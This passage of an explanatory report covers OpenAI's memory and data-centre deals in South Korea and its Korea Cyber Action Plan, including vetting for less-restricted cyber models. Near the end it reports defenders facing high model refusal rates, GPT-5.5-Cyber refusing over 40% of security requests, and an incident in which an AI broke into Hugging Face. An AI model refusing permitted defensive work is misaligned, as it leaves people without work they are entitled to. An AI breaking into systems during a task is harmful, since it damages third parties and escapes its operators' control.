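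HBM reduces the wait for data by stacking DRAM chips and connecting them to the processor through a very large number of short links, so far more data can move at once. A company can also reduce memory traffic by serving many users each time it reads the model's weights, and many large models use only some of their weights for each token. But each conversation needs its own memory, because the model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed. Long documents and AI agents that work for hours increase the amount stored.

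HBM also takes roughly three times as much silicon to store the same amount of data as DDR5, the current standard for ordinary computer memory, according to Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, an article on a hardware blog. A factory that switches to HBM therefore produces much less memory overall, so demand from AI companies can raise the price of memory for phones and laptops, even though they contain no HBM.

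### What 900,000 wafer starts a month means

Memory makers print hundreds of chips on each wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. A wafer start is one wafer entering production, so 900,000 wafer starts a month equals 10.8 million wafers a year.

To compare this with world capacity, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40 percent of global DRAM* used estimates from the research company TechInsights. These put DRAM capacity at 2.07 million wafer starts a month in 2024 and forecast about 2.25 million for 2025. On the 2025 figure, the share is

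900,000 ÷ 2,250,000 = 40%.

Other estimates of capacity change the answer somewhat.

| Estimate of world DRAM capacity | Wafers a month | 900,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| TechInsights, for 2024 | 2.07 million | 43% |
| TechInsights, forecast for 2025 | 2.25 million | 40% |
| Forecast for 2026 in Wccftech's *AI Sparks a DRAM Supercycle After Years of Stagnation* | 1.955 million | 46% |

The forecast for 2026 is lower than the one for 2025, so the two probably count capacity differently, and the evidence doesn't support a figure more precise than "about two fifths". Demand of 900,000 wafers a month would also be large for the chip industry as a whole, at about 9% of capacity for all chips made on 300mm wafers, which TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* (2025) forecasts at a little over 10 million a month.

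All of these shares compare OpenAI's figure with factories that already existed or would soon open. But OpenAI wrote that Samsung and SK hynix planned to "scale up production" towards the target. If the 900,000 wafers came entirely from new factories, they would make up about 29% of the enlarged total (900,000 ÷ 3,150,000), and other buyers would lose no supply. However, memory factories take years to build. Borecraft reports that SK hynix's new M15X plant would start at 10,000 wafers a month, one-ninetieth of the target, and that Samsung's P5 plant would not be ready until 2028.

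SK hynix could not have met the target alone. Its HBM capacity was about 160,000 wafers a month in late 2025, according to Korean press reports summarised by the market research company TrendForce (2025). Another TrendForce summary put HBM at around 30% of SK hynix's DRAM capacity. Together, these figures imply a total DRAM capacity of roughly 530,000 wafers a month, which would have fallen well short of the target even if SK hynix had devoted all of it to the project.

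### A target or an order?

The parties described the 900,000 figure differently. OpenAI presented it as a combined production target for Samsung and SK hynix. Samsung said OpenAI's projected demand could reach "up to" that amount and promised to contribute. SK said SK hynix would build a system able to meet OpenAI's demand for HBM up to that level, and noted that this was more than double the industry's total capacity. According to Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional*, presidential adviser Kim Yong-beom said OpenAI was "seeking to order" the 900,000.

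A month after the signing, SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, told a conference that OpenAI had asked for 900,000 units of HBM a month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chey Tae-won* (2025). If "units" means finished stacks, this is a far smaller request than the same number of wafers, because one wafer holds hundreds of chips and a stack needs only a dozen or so. Chey or his translator was probably speaking loosely, since SK's own statement refers to wafers.

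Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, also claims that OpenAI agreed to buy raw, uncut wafers and could decide later what to make from them. This is hard to reconcile with SK's statement that SK hynix agreed to supply HBM, a finished product. At the time, Tom's Hardware left open who would cut the wafers and assemble the memory.

*Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026), an article in The Korea Herald, describes the arrangement as "a production target, not a binding order". OpenAI told Samsung and SK how much memory it might eventually want, and they agreed to plan for it. Claims that OpenAI bought or reserved 40% of the world's DRAM are therefore wrong.

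OpenAI, Samsung and SK all had an interest in making the demand forecast as large as possible, though it may still have been sincere. Memory makers can lose heavily if they expand too far and prices fall, so a big customer that wants more factories has to persuade them that demand will last. Samsung and SK also benefited from announcing a famous customer.

### Memory supply and prices since the agreements

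Neither Samsung nor SK hynix has published how much memory it has supplied to OpenAI under Stargate. The amount is hard to estimate partly because AI companies can get HBM without ordering it from a memory maker. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI processors, buys HBM and includes it in the processors it sells. SK's October statement included support for OpenAI's purchases of such processors. OpenAI will need more memory of its own as it develops an AI processor with the American chip designer Broadcom.

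Altman was still negotiating over memory in July 2026. He met Chey in San Francisco on 24 July to discuss HBM and DRAM, and was due to meet Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, the next day to discuss both kinds of memory and chip manufacturing, according to Han (2026) in *Sam Altman*, an article for the Korean news site Edaily. In September, Kim Kyoung-hoon said OpenAI was also talking to Samsung about its own processors as a longer-term matter, Shin (2026) reported in *Enterprise ChatGPT Use Surges 28-Fold in a Year*.

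By the autumn, Samsung and SK hynix had the advantage over buyers. Jie reported that Samsung had sold out its 2027 supply of HBM, and that SK hynix considered its output through 2029 effectively accounted for, although this included amounts that customers were still negotiating as well as firm contracts. Kim Ki-tae, SK hynix's head of HBM sales, said that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply. OpenAI may have some of those contracts, but its 2025 letter of intent would give it little protection if other customers had signed first or offered more.

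One of those customers, Nvidia, announced a long-term partnership with SK hynix in July to secure memory supplies and develop new memory together (NVIDIA, 2026). This could help OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's processors, but it could also leave less memory for the processors OpenAI is developing itself.

TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise by 121% in 2027, Jie reported. The average covers several generations of HBM, and buyers are moving to HBM4, the newest and most expensive, so it would rise even if no individual price changed. Still, TrendForce attributes part of the increase to tight supply.

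It is unclear how much OpenAI contributed to high memory prices. Wccftech, citing TrendForce, reported that DRAM suppliers' stocks had fallen to 3.3 weeks of supply, the lowest in seven years and well below the normal ten or so. It attributed the shortage to the conversion of production lines to HBM and to general demand from data centres. News that one buyer might want two fifths of the world's output could plausibly have led others to order early, raising prices before OpenAI bought anything. But many other large buyers were active at the same time, and nobody has produced an estimate that separates OpenAI's effect from theirs.

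### The Korean data centres

The planned data centres were small. In October 2025, the Korean government said that OpenAI would form joint ventures with Samsung SDS and SK Telecom to build two of them, with an initial capacity of 20 megawatts (Kim and Jin, 2026, *OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom set to start building data centres*, Reuters). The Asia Business Daily later reported that each would have a capacity of 20 megawatts, and that one would be in South Jeolla Province in the southwest and the other in Pohang, a city on the southeast coast.

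A data centre's capacity is usually given as the electrical power it can use. If an AI processor needs two to three kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 20 megawatts would run about 7,000 to 10,000 processors. In the blueprint, OpenAI describes an American project with about 400,000 processors. The plan for Stargate in the United States is 10 gigawatts, according to ZUM News, or 250 times the combined capacity of the two Korean centres.

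In December 2025, Kim Kyoung-hoon said that OpenAI was running two Stargate projects in Korea and that a team from its headquarters had visited Seoul that week to meet Samsung and SK. He gave no investment figures. Lokmat Times reported that the partners were still looking for the best site for the SK Telecom centre. Kim said time was the most crucial factor in construction.

On 11 February 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a parliamentary hearing that OpenAI and its partners were preparing to start construction in March, but no groundbreaking took place that month. SK Telecom, however, told Reuters that the timing was still under review, and Samsung SDS declined to comment. An OpenAI official told The Asia Business Daily that the groundbreaking was still under discussion and that it was difficult to confirm a date. An official in Bae's ministry said that the project was only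 at its first step and that the ministry had not yet provided any concrete administrative support.

OpenAI was meanwhile cutting back elsewhere. In April it paused Stargate in Britain, citing regulation and energy costs, as it reined in spending before a planned stock market listing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). It then dropped a data centre plan in Norway, and a spokesperson said an alternative made more financial sense because it stayed within spending already contracted, DigitalToday reported. Kwon described the Korean discussions as productive in May, shortly after both decisions.

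President Lee met Altman alone in San Francisco on 24 July. In a speech that day, Altman praised the country's AI infrastructure projects and called for bold investment, but Han's account of the meetings includes no new commitment from OpenAI to build in Korea. SK announced a much larger plan with Nvidia the same day. The two companies signed letters of intent for a partnership worth more than $500 billion, including a 2-gigawatt data centre that SK Telecom would build. The letters do not guarantee construction, but they show that OpenAI had become one of several possible partners for SK, and a small one compared with Nvidia.

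On 9 September Kim Kyoung-hoon attributed the delay to the time needed to adjust the plan. The technology was developing so quickly that OpenAI now needed a somewhat different data centre from the one it had imagined the previous October. According to Ahn, Kim told reporters that he would have liked to announce more on the Korean office's first anniversary but that it was too early. He hoped to have good news soon.

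*Firmus развернёт для OpenAI ИИ ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026), published the next day by the Russian technology site ServerNews, drew on the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics and Korean media to report that the project had hardly moved. Unnamed sources said that the companies had suspended it because they could not find a site with enough power and water. SK said that there had been no progress since it signed the letter of intent, while OpenAI said only that the project was under discussion.

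ServerNews is a weak source for the details because it repeats others' reporting and puts both data centres in the southwest, whereas The Asia Business Daily put one in Pohang. SK's statement deserves more weight than the anonymous explanation because SK is a party to the project and had little to gain from saying that nothing had happened. SK's account is also consistent with what Kwon and Kim said, since companies can hold friendly discussions for a year without deciding anything.

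The two explanations for the delay, OpenAI's changed needs and the trouble finding a site, may both be true. Korea had approved larger data centres, so it is hard to believe that it had no suitable place for a 20-megawatt one. But if OpenAI now wanted a much bigger one, that would explain both. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not said how its needs changed.

While Korea waited, OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with the Australian company Firmus for dedicated computing capacity at two sites in Malaysia, according to W.Media's *Firmus signs OpenAI as anchor while contracted capacity passes 900 MW* (2026). The 900 megawatts in the headline is Firmus's total for all its customers, and OpenAI's share is not public. The deal suggests that OpenAI still wanted capacity in Asia and was willing to rent it from a company that already had sites.

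Altman returned to Korea on the evening of Friday 30 October. The next day he met about 50 Samsung executives in Yongin, south of Seoul, and they discussed how AI could make Samsung's business more competitive. He also had lunch with Chey and executives from SK hynix and SK Telecom. Jie treats memory and money as OpenAI's two main problems on the trip. OpenAI did not announce a site during the visit and still had not done so by early December.

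### Korean data centres under construction

Data centres were being built in Korea during the same period. The three below had all broken ground by the end of November 2026.

| Site | Owner | Power | Construction began | Planned opening | Established link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulsan | SK Telecom, with Amazon Web Services | 100 MW at first, with plans for about 900 MW | August 2025 | Second half of 2027 | None |
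| Gumi | Samsung SDS | 60 MW, expandable to 120 MW | November 2026 | End of 2028 | None |
| Donghae | GS Group | 100 MW at first, then 1.2 GW and 2.4 GW | November 2026 | First half of 2028 for 100 MW, 2029 and 2030 for the rest | None; no tenant named |

Ulsan, an industrial city in the southeast, is the most advanced site. SK broke ground there over a month before it signed with OpenAI, and its partner there is Amazon's cloud computing business. In September 2026 Chey said that the project had "almost come all the way to 900 megawatts". The summary of *SK chairman calls for sustainable AI biz model amid investment boom* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes that capacity as already under construction. But *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* (Lee, 2026) describes it as a planned expansion that Chey hoped to announce soon. Lee's version fits the quotation better,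 so the only capacity SK had clearly started to build was the original 100 megawatts.

The Gumi project is separate from Stargate, though the two are easy to confuse because Samsung SDS is OpenAI's partner and Gumi is in the same province as Pohang. Samsung SDS announced its investment in Gumi in January 2026, a month before the press reported OpenAI's plan for Pohang. *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* (Nam, 2026) describes a centre for Samsung's own companies and outside customers, partly for training industrial robots, and mentions no role for OpenAI. Customers will be able to install their own processors there, so OpenAI could become a customer, but there is no evidence that it has asked to.

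Donghae, on the east coast, is the largest site. President Lee attended the groundbreaking on 28 November, and his office called the data centre the biggest AI infrastructure facility in Asia. Only the first 100 megawatts had building and power permits, according to Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026). GS's new data centre company describes the larger numbers as the scale of its plans and does not define them as the power its computers will use, so they are not directly comparable with the capacity of a finished centre.

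Even so, the first stage at Donghae alone would have two and a half times the power of both planned OpenAI centres, and GS began construction five months after creating a company for the project. In Gumi, Samsung SDS began construction ten months after announcing its data centre. Construction of a data centre in Korea can evidently start within a year when the owner has chosen a site and committed its own money.

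### Electricity, sites and money

Electricity is the most frequently mentioned obstacle. An AI data centre draws power day and night, and Korea already has most of its AI infrastructure around Seoul. The government therefore wants new centres in other regions. On 20 November 2026 the science ministry issued draft rules that would exempt data centres of up to 50 megawatts outside the capital region from an assessment of their effect on the grid, Voltgrid News reported. At 20 megawatts each, the planned OpenAI centres would have qualified.

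Larger centres would still need the assessment, but Gangwon Province completed the one for Donghae within three months. Supplying the power may be harder than approving it. GS chose the east coast because it has power stations and seawater that could be used for cooling, but press reports on the groundbreaking did not identify a power source or the new transmission lines that would bring 1.2 gigawatts to the site by 2029.

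Foreign companies may also insist on clean electricity. In a contributed article, *Why Google and Meta turned away from Korea*, Choi (2026) reports that staff from the two companies visited Korea in 2026 to discuss renewable power for possible data centres with local start-ups. Choi blames the companies' reluctance on the supply of clean energy. OpenAI has not given this as a reason for its own delay.

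GS expects to spend about 15 trillion won on buildings, power and cooling for the first 1.2 gigawatts at Donghae and 30 trillion for the whole site, or roughly 12.5 billion won per megawatt. Processors and memory could bring the total to 120 trillion won, or 50 billion per megawatt, with about three quarters going to equipment. *South Korea Breaks Ground on Asia's Largest AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) converts the full amount to nearly $90 billion.

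SK's new data centre company, SK Hyper, estimates that its 5-gigawatt first phase will cost $350 billion, including equipment, and is looking for outside investors, according to EconoTimes' *SK Hyper Seeks Outside Funding for Five-Gigawatt Data Center Phase* (2026). That is $70 million per megawatt, almost twice the figure for Donghae. The two companies may be assuming different processors or prices.

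At those rates, a 20-megawatt centre would cost about $750 million to $1.4 billion. OpenAI and its partners intend to spend up to $500 billion in the United States, so lack of funds is unlikely to have stopped the original Korean plan. A centre of several hundred megawatts would be harder for OpenAI to fund while it was reducing its commitments before a stock market listing. Chey has also warned that a bubble could form if investment in AI does not earn enough, The Korea Times reported. SK would be risking its own money in any joint venture, so it has reason to want firm commitments from OpenAI before it builds.

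Such delays are also common outside Korea. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (Jeong Seung-pil, 정승필, 2026) cites a count of at least 47 large data centre projects in the United States that were delayed, withdrawn or refused permission in 2026. Some of Stargate's American sites were among those with power and permit problems. The Korean project is unusual mainly because OpenAI had not publicly named a site, so it had not reached the stage at which such problems normally arise.

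Renting may now be a quicker way for OpenAI to get computing power in Korea than building a data centre with Samsung or SK. OpenAI chose to rent in Malaysia, and it is already talking to Korean operators about running its models on their equipment. GS and Samsung SDS will both have space available in 2028. But Korean engineers would learn less about OpenAI's methods from a rental arrangement than they would have from the joint ventures.

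## How the Korea Cyber Action Plan gives access to AI models

OpenAI already had the models for the Korea Cyber Action Plan, so unlike the data centres, the plan needed no site or construction. OpenAI's main problem was deciding who should get the models, because those that can find and patch flaws can also help attackers, as Kwon had acknowledged in Seoul.

OpenAI checks the user as well as the request, and relaxes the restrictions for people it trusts, because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A hospital's security team testing its own server may type much the same thing as a criminal trying to break into it. If the model refuses both, the hospital loses a useful tool, and if it answers both, OpenAI has helped a criminal. By August 2026 many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted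 new model* (2026).

### Korea's recent breaches

Korean organisations reported 2,383 cyber intrusions in 2025, up 26% from 1,887 the year before, according to government figures in DigitalToday. They reported another 1,236 in the first half of 2026, up 19.5% from a year earlier but down 8.4% from the second half of 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea sees sharp rise in cyber-breach reports* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, because several large breaches made companies more aware of their duty to report.

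Counts of attempted attacks are even harder to interpret. The foreign ministry and its affiliates recorded nearly 100,000 hacking attempts in the first half of 2026, but an expert told The Korea Times that the agencies had detected and blocked all of them.

The large breaches show more clearly what went wrong. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), Korea's privacy regulator, imposed all the fines in this table.

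| Company | Came to light | Affected | Fine | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, mobile operator | April 2025 | 23.2 million users | 134.8 billion won | Missed malware and neglected security updates |
| KT, telecoms company | September 2025 | 16,647 subscribers | 54.0 billion won | Weak access controls on its own network |
| Coupang, online retailer | November 2025 | 33.67 million accounts | 624.7 billion won | Poor basic security management |

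SK Telecom detected an intruder in February 2022 but did not check for malware, and the hacker took its customers' data three years later, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion KRW*. The company has sued to overturn the fine, according to a news report in the files of the US Trade Representative.

A former employee got into Coupang accounts and went unnoticed for months (Eom and Kang, 2026, *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach*). About a third of Coupang's fine was for collecting data without consent, which was unrelated to the leak. The science ministry counted 33.67 million affected accounts in its investigation (Nam, 2026, *Korean gov't confirms 33.67 mil. user records leaked in Coupang breach*). The regulator later put the total at about 37 million people, including 4.33 million who were not members (Jung, 2026, *Record-Breaking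 620 Billion Won Fine for Coupang*).

KT's breach was much smaller, but the company made it harder to investigate. KT found malware on its servers in March 2024, did not report it, and later deleted the logs from 10 servers, according to PIPC (2026). The regulator identified 38 infected servers but could not establish what the hackers had done on them. It also referred LG Uplus, another mobile operator, to investigators for scrapping servers before the regulator could examine them.

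An AI model that finds software flaws would have helped with only some of these breaches. It might have found the weaknesses in a KT website that let hackers reach the company's servers. It would have done little to stop a former employee at Coupang, and it could not have kept a company from deleting its logs. SK Telecom had neglected updates that already existed, so it did not need a new way to find flaws. OpenAI's offer is better suited to the attacks Korea expects than to the breaches it has had. In January 2026 the government predicted that AI-based attacks would begin in earnest that year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cyber Incident Reports Up 26% Last Year*. The arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in April made the danger seem much closer.

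### From the April plan to Korea

OpenAI developed its approach in the United States that same month. On 16 April it named the first organisations in TAC, writing in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Five days later it demonstrated its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to about 50 federal security staff in Washington. It also began briefing the other members of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

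The action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* followed on 29 April. In it, OpenAI argues that restricting the best models to a few partners would waste a temporary advantage, because criminals will use whatever AI they can get and other developers will soon match the leading American models. OpenAI instead favours "controlled acceleration", in which many trusted defenders get the models quickly and those with the most powerful versions face the strictest checks.

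The April plan has five parts, which OpenAI calls pillars. Korea's plan covers mainly the first.

| Pillar of the April plan | What OpenAI announced for Korea in May |
|---|---|
| Wider access for defenders | GTAC for public bodies, TAC for major companies |
| Coordination between governments and industry | Briefings, demonstrations and further talks |
| Security of OpenAI's own models | Nothing specific to Korea |
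| Monitoring and control of use | The general rules of TAC and GTAC |
| Tools for ordinary people | Nothing specific to Korea |

OpenAI devoted only two sentences of the April plan to allied countries, saying it would extend TAC to them over time. It wrote more about small hospitals, school districts and water utilities in the United States, which it hoped to reach through security companies and other intermediaries. Press reports of the Korean plan mention ministries, public institutions and major companies, but no such route for small organizations. The gap is noticeable because OpenAI's economic blueprint had listed unequal access for small firms as one of Korea's four obstacles.

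The Korean plan is also part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity initiative, launched in May. Daybreak combines OpenAI's models with Codex, its coding agent, so that a security team can review code, check the outside software it relies on and test fixes, DigitalToday reported. OpenAI uses TAC and GTAC to determine who may use the less restricted models. It has since changed the names, and TAC is now "Daybreak Access".

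### The three parts of the Korean plan

The briefings and demonstrations began with Sasha Baker's workshop on 18 May, before the plan was named. According to DigitalToday, the science ministry asked OpenAI to share information on AI security threats and help it respond to them, and the two sides agreed to keep talking. This information could be as useful as the models, because OpenAI sees how people around the world try to misuse its products and no Korean agency can. But reports of the workshop mention no commitment to share particular information or to share it by a set date.

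Korea joined GTAC, the second part of the plan, on 26 May. It joined together with Japan, after the United States and Canada, which is why some reports call it the third country in GTAC and others call it one of four. Britain, Australia and New Zealand were not among the four, although OpenAI had started briefing Five Eyes members a month earlier. Financial News reported that OpenAI was also talking to European countries.

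OpenAI's terms limit GTAC to defensive work on government systems, approved government missions and infrastructure that a government has confirmed as protected. A ministry could use it to check its own software, or perhaps a power grid, but not for offensive operations. If the National Intelligence Service, which attended the May workshop, joined, the same ban would apply to it. Contractors may use GTAC only for government work that OpenAI has approved, and security companies may not build it into products they sell.

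Under the third part, OpenAI would extend TAC to large companies in critical industries. BizHankook gives energy, finance and telecommunications as examples. SK Telecom and KT would fit this description. Coupang, which had the largest breach, is in none of these industries, but the list may not be complete. Finance was a priority from the start. OpenAI put it first among the industries in its April plan, and Korea's financial regulator and Financial Security Institute both took part in the workshop.

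### How an organisation gets access

A Korean electricity company that wanted to use the models would go through five steps, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* and the application form. These are the rules from late 2026, and the details may have differed in May.

1. The company completes a form that identifies the organisation and describes the security work it has in mind. An authorised member of staff confirms that the answers are accurate.
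2. Persona, a company that checks identities, contacts the applicant to verify the business. OpenAI also requires a government-issued identity document.
3. OpenAI decides whether the company is eligible, and for which models. Approval is not automatic, and buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee it.
4. An administrator at the company switches on access for particular staff or projects. It is off by default, so approval alone changes nothing.
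5. Staff use the model on systems that the company owns or has explicit permission to test.

Kwon said that OpenAI used a separate procedure for public institutions because their requirements often differ from those of companies, according to DigitalToday's *OpenAI CSO says GTAC broader than Anthropic's Glasswing*. In April, Axios had reported that government applicants were going through the same checks as businesses. OpenAI probably introduced the separate procedure between the two reports, since it announced on 29 April that it would expand TAC for governments.

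The terms put most of the responsibility on the customer. The customer must limit access to staff who need it, report any suspected misuse at once, and tell OpenAI if the information on its form changes. It may not share or sell access without OpenAI's written consent. If someone uses the customer's account in breach of the terms and a third party suffers damage, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Governments are exempt from this clause if their own law forbids them to accept it.

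OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for the safety of its services or its business. According to the April plan, automated systems check for signs of abuse while people use the models, and OpenAI later compares activity with intelligence on known attackers to find hostile users or stolen accounts. If it finds a problem, it can ask users to prove their identity again, reduce how much they can use the models, move them to a lower level of access or remove them.

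From 1 June 2026, individual members with access to the most permissive models also had to turn on account security stronger than a password, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system resisted phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing their login details.

### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-Cyber and their successors

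When Kwon spoke in Seoul, OpenAI's main general model was GPT-5.5, and the company had released GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group 20 days earlier. DigitalToday's *OpenAI expands cooperation with South Korean government* reported that GTAC participants would receive GPT-5.5-Cyber.

OpenAI uses automated filters, separate from the model, to block requests that look dangerous. It also trains the model itself to refuse some requests. TAC relaxed the filters for approved users of GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI also trained the model to refuse less often. The table is based on the descriptions in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

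| Access in May 2026 | Restrictions | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with an ordinary account | Standard | Writing secure software, reviewing code, patching |
| GPT-5.5 with TAC | Fewer refusals for approved defenders | Assessing reported flaws, analysing malware, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewest refusals, with stronger checks on the user | Authorised tests in which a security team simulates an attack |

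OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5. The model was not much more capable, and OpenAI did not expect it to do better on every security test. The company recommended GPT-5.5 with TAC to most defenders. A Korean institution with access only to GPT-5.5 with TAC would therefore have had nearly the same technical ability for everyday defence, and would have noticed the difference mainly when simulating attacks.

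On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two levels of access, as described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue relaxes the filters on general models, much as TAC had done. Daybreak Red also gives access to the specialised cyber models. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is based on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol.

To compare refusals, OpenAI gave the models a set of advanced security requests and counted how many each would carry out.

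| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself refuses requests of this kind, even without the filters. The results don't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work, and they measure whether a model complies with a request, not how well it carries it out. But security researchers had reason to complain about GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model that Korea was due to receive, because it refused more than 40% of the requests.

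OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some specialised tasks. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at showing that known flaws were exploitable in a controlled setting, but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it wrote shorter reports. OpenAI used it to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

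By December OpenAI had released another cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, and several newer general ones. OpenAI's current rules are as follows.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Generally standard restrictions | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | Existing users only |
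| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Available |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Only with separate approval |

On 1 February 2027, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API, which customers use to connect their own software to its models. Anyone in Korea who has built a security tool around GPT-5.5-Cyber will have to switch to a newer model by then.

Kwon told reporters that GTAC would always provide the latest models, not a specific one. The rules have since become more complicated. An organisation with only Blue gets OpenAI's newest general models with the standard restrictions, and even Red does not guarantee GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI has a sensible reason to be stricter. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-6 Astra after the model reached what the company classes as critical hacking ability in safety tests. But when OpenAI promised Korea the latest models in May, it did not mention a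 further approval for the best one.

### Where Korean data would go

A model has to read an organisation's software to find flaws in it. The code may reveal how a ministry or power company protects itself, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. Korean law also strictly limits the transfer of personal data abroad.

Kwon said OpenAI had made data residency available in Korea "for a while now" and that data stays in the country when the company processes it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. He said OpenAI could also avoid storing data at all, as it already did for some customers.

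Data residency normally means that a customer's stored data stays in the country, while inference residency means that the model's computation takes place there too. Kwon used the term "data residency" but talked about processing, and in BizHankook's translation he says outright that OpenAI processes the data domestically. It isn't clear from reports of the press conference whether the cyber models would run on Korean servers. A Korean agency would need written confirmation of where they run before it sent OpenAI any sensitive code.

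Organisations that want OpenAI to store none of their data must request an option called zero data retention separately, even after approval for Daybreak. OpenAI warns customers not to assume that switching on Daybreak changes how it stores their data. To use GPT-6 Cyber without stored data, customers generally need a further arrangement called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI probably requires this because it cannot easily investigate misuse if it has kept no record of what a customer did.

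### What OpenAI has not published

The full text of the Korea Cyber Action Plan does not appear to be public. OpenAI issued a statement in Korean, which MLex summarised, but apparently no separate document like the one for the United States. Most of what is known about the plan comes from the press conference and the ministry's announcement.

Neither side announced a budget, a timetable or a target for the number of institutions or repaired flaws. OpenAI did not name any of the Korean companies it was talking to, and it admitted some of them to the plan only later. It published no prices, but DigitalToday reported that customers pay by the token, at rates they negotiate individually with OpenAI's sales team.

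On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a much larger commitment of $1 billion in subsidised access, which OpenAI wanted organisations to use within six months. The first recipients were to include American water companies, electricity grids, local governments and small banks. OpenAI said it would extend the scheme to partner countries in the following weeks, but it did not name Korea or set aside an amount for it.

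The plan sets no targets, so it is hard to judge whether it succeeds. Korea fulfilled the plan's most concrete promise by joining GTAC a day before Kwon announced the plan.

### Can vetting give defenders a head start?

OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards. In August it also acknowledged that models with fewer restrictions carry extra risks, from the people who use them and from the models themselves.

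This is consistent with Kwon's argument, which requires only that defenders gain more than attackers. Someone who fails the checks has to use a weaker model, steal an approved account or wait. Even imperfect checks can give defenders valuable time. The checks also leave a record of who had access, which makes misuse easier to trace.

It is uncertain how long Korean agencies will keep their lead. Kwon expected cyber capabilities to be "far more widely spread" within a year. OpenAI sells the tools and so benefits from urgency, but its own releases suggest that he was right about the pace. Within about six months of his speech, GPT-5.5-Cyber was two generations old. If competitors follow at a similar pace, a Korean agency that spends a year on procurement will lose most of its lead.

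The checks are less effective against insiders than against strangers. They can confirm that a company is genuine and its work legitimate, but not that every employee is honest or that the company will remove access when someone leaves. The breach at Coupang, a genuine company, came from a former employee. OpenAI makes each customer responsible for controlling its own staff's access, so the scheme depends on the careful access control that Korean regulators found missing at Coupang.

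OpenAI required individual members of Daybreak to use hardware security keys from 1 September. In an e-mail that a user posted on bubbles.town, the company said that access to more permissive models could make these accounts more attractive to attackers. The website is obscure, but the requirement matches the one OpenAI announced in August.

The risk grows with the number of users. By September OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces. Suppose that each had only a 0.1% chance of a serious compromise in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one would be

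1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%.

The 0.1% is only an assumption, but broad access makes some misuse very likely even if each customer is careful. It therefore matters how quickly OpenAI notices misuse and how much damage an attacker can do first. In September OpenAI published the number of organisations it had approved, but not how many accounts it had suspended or how long it took to detect misuse. The two missing figures would be much better evidence of whether the safeguards work than the number of approvals.

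Vetting users doesn't prevent a model from misbehaving while an honest person is using it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, it had to explain that the model wasn't involved in a recent incident in which AI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI advises customers to keep security work away from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and to have a second system review risky actions before they happen. Korean agencies would need to follow that advice even if OpenAI had vetted them carefully.

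A head start also has little value until somebody repairs the flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives figures from the company's work on 65 open-source projects. AI-assisted research had found 1,885 possible problems. OpenAI and its partners had produced 661 patches, and the projects' maintainers had accepted 458 of them. The 69% acceptance rate is encouraging, but there was only about one accepted patch for every four possible problems. Some of the remaining findings may be harmless or mistaken. The rest are known but unfixed flaws, and an organisation that used the models to find flaws faster than it could repair them would have to guard the list very carefully.

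## What Korean agencies and companies have done with the access

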